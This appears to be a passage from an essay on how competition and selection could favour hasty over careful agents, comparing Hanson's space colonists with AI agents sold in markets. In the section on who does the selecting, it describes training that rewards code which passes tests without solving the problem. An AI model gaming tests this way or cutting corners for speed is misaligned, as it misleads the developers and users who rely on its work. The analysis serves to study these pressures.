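In Hanson's terms, selection favours the maximum sustainable speed, at which one seed from each colony survives on average. If all trips are equally long, colonists who wait about 200 years before leaving will lead at the frontier. A lineage that always leaves after 180 years gets further ahead with every successful trip but soon dies out, while one that waits 220 years multiplies but falls behind.

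Hanson also finds that the colonists would have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the frontier. They care about their position relative to the frontier rather than the date, so they would accept a reward in a thousand years as readily as one today if it left their descendants equally far forward. An investment that made them fall behind would be worth less to them, however much it produced.

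Selection among space colonists can favour both speed and patience. It can also be wasteful, because colonists use up resources just to arrive a little sooner. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star. He says that whether reckless or careful descendants prevail will depend on how strongly they coordinate.

### Where the argument could fail

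The premise that agents inherit haste holds well for exact copies of a model but less well for its successors. A developer can train the next version to check its work more often, whereas biological parents can't choose their offspring's traits. Agents might also vary little if most came from a few companies. Hendrycks imagines a single responsible developer supplying the whole market, though he considers this highly improbable. But agents built on the same model can still differ in their instructions, which strongly affected play in the AI race game. A company could copy a successful rival's instructions without changing the model.

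A hasty agent may also fail to win, for instance when customers' assistants collect offers before choosing. Even when speed does win, selection favours haste only if the owner notices that speed was the reason. Companies that copy a successful agent may copy its low price or polite manner but not its haste.

The premise that others bear the harm from haste is plausible where the harm is hard to trace or comes late. It is weaker for software that a company runs itself, since a hasty programming agent leaves its owner with the bugs. Lawsuits and insurance can also make those who cause harm pay for some of it. In the example with accidents, this would help only if the hasty type lost at least as much as it gained by winning more often.

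People could correct the result in later rounds by replacing a careless agent as soon as its mistakes appeared, as long as careful agents remained on the market. But Smaldino and McElreath's replications show that even frequent checks with severe penalties may not be enough, because others imitate those who happen to escape punishment.

### One decisive race or many small ones

Selection requires repeated races, so a single decisive race can't show which type does better over time. In the example, the hasty type would win one race 70 percent of the time, even with a 40 percent chance of an accident each round. Over ten typical rounds with that risk, it would win seven times but have four accidents, and the careful type would end up with 76 percent of the resources.

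Over many races, the harm caused by haste has time to appear, and luck matters less. The careful type has a 30 percent chance of winning a single race, but it almost never wins most of a hundred. If the harm is small or falls on everyone, repetition makes haste nearly certain to spread.

*Space races*, which examines how quickly a civilisation could settle the universe, argues that competition has little time to change the behaviour of Hanson's colonists if their seeds travel very long distances, because there are few generations between the first colony and the last. The colonists may then keep the strategies of whoever launched them. The same could be true if one AI system gained a lasting lead. Its behaviour would depend on its developer's choices and any earlier selection, and later competition could no longer correct it.

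### Who does the selecting

Markets, developers and users may favour different agents because different parts of an agent's work are visible to each. A market rewards whatever brings in money, which may be just a fast reply. Poor work can lose an agent business if customers return, leave honest reviews or warn each other. A tourist who books one dinner has little chance to do any of this, but a company that orders from the same supplier every week can learn which agent checks its stock.

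Developers select agents before release by choosing which versions to keep and which answers to reward in training. They can give an agent a long task and examine the result a month later, which most customers would never do. They can also reject a version they might have sold, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

But developers can also make the same mistake as the journals that Smaldino and McElreath describe. If a programming agent earns a reward whenever its code passes a test, training may favour code that passes without solving the problem. An agent that quickly wrote such code would look better than one that took longer to find a real solution. Competition between developers increases this risk, because long tests delay the release.

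Users who run the same agent on their own work for months are in a better position to select for care than one-time users, because they have to live with the agent's mistakes. To compare two agents fairly, they would have to count the hours spent on later repairs as well as the time each agent took to finish.
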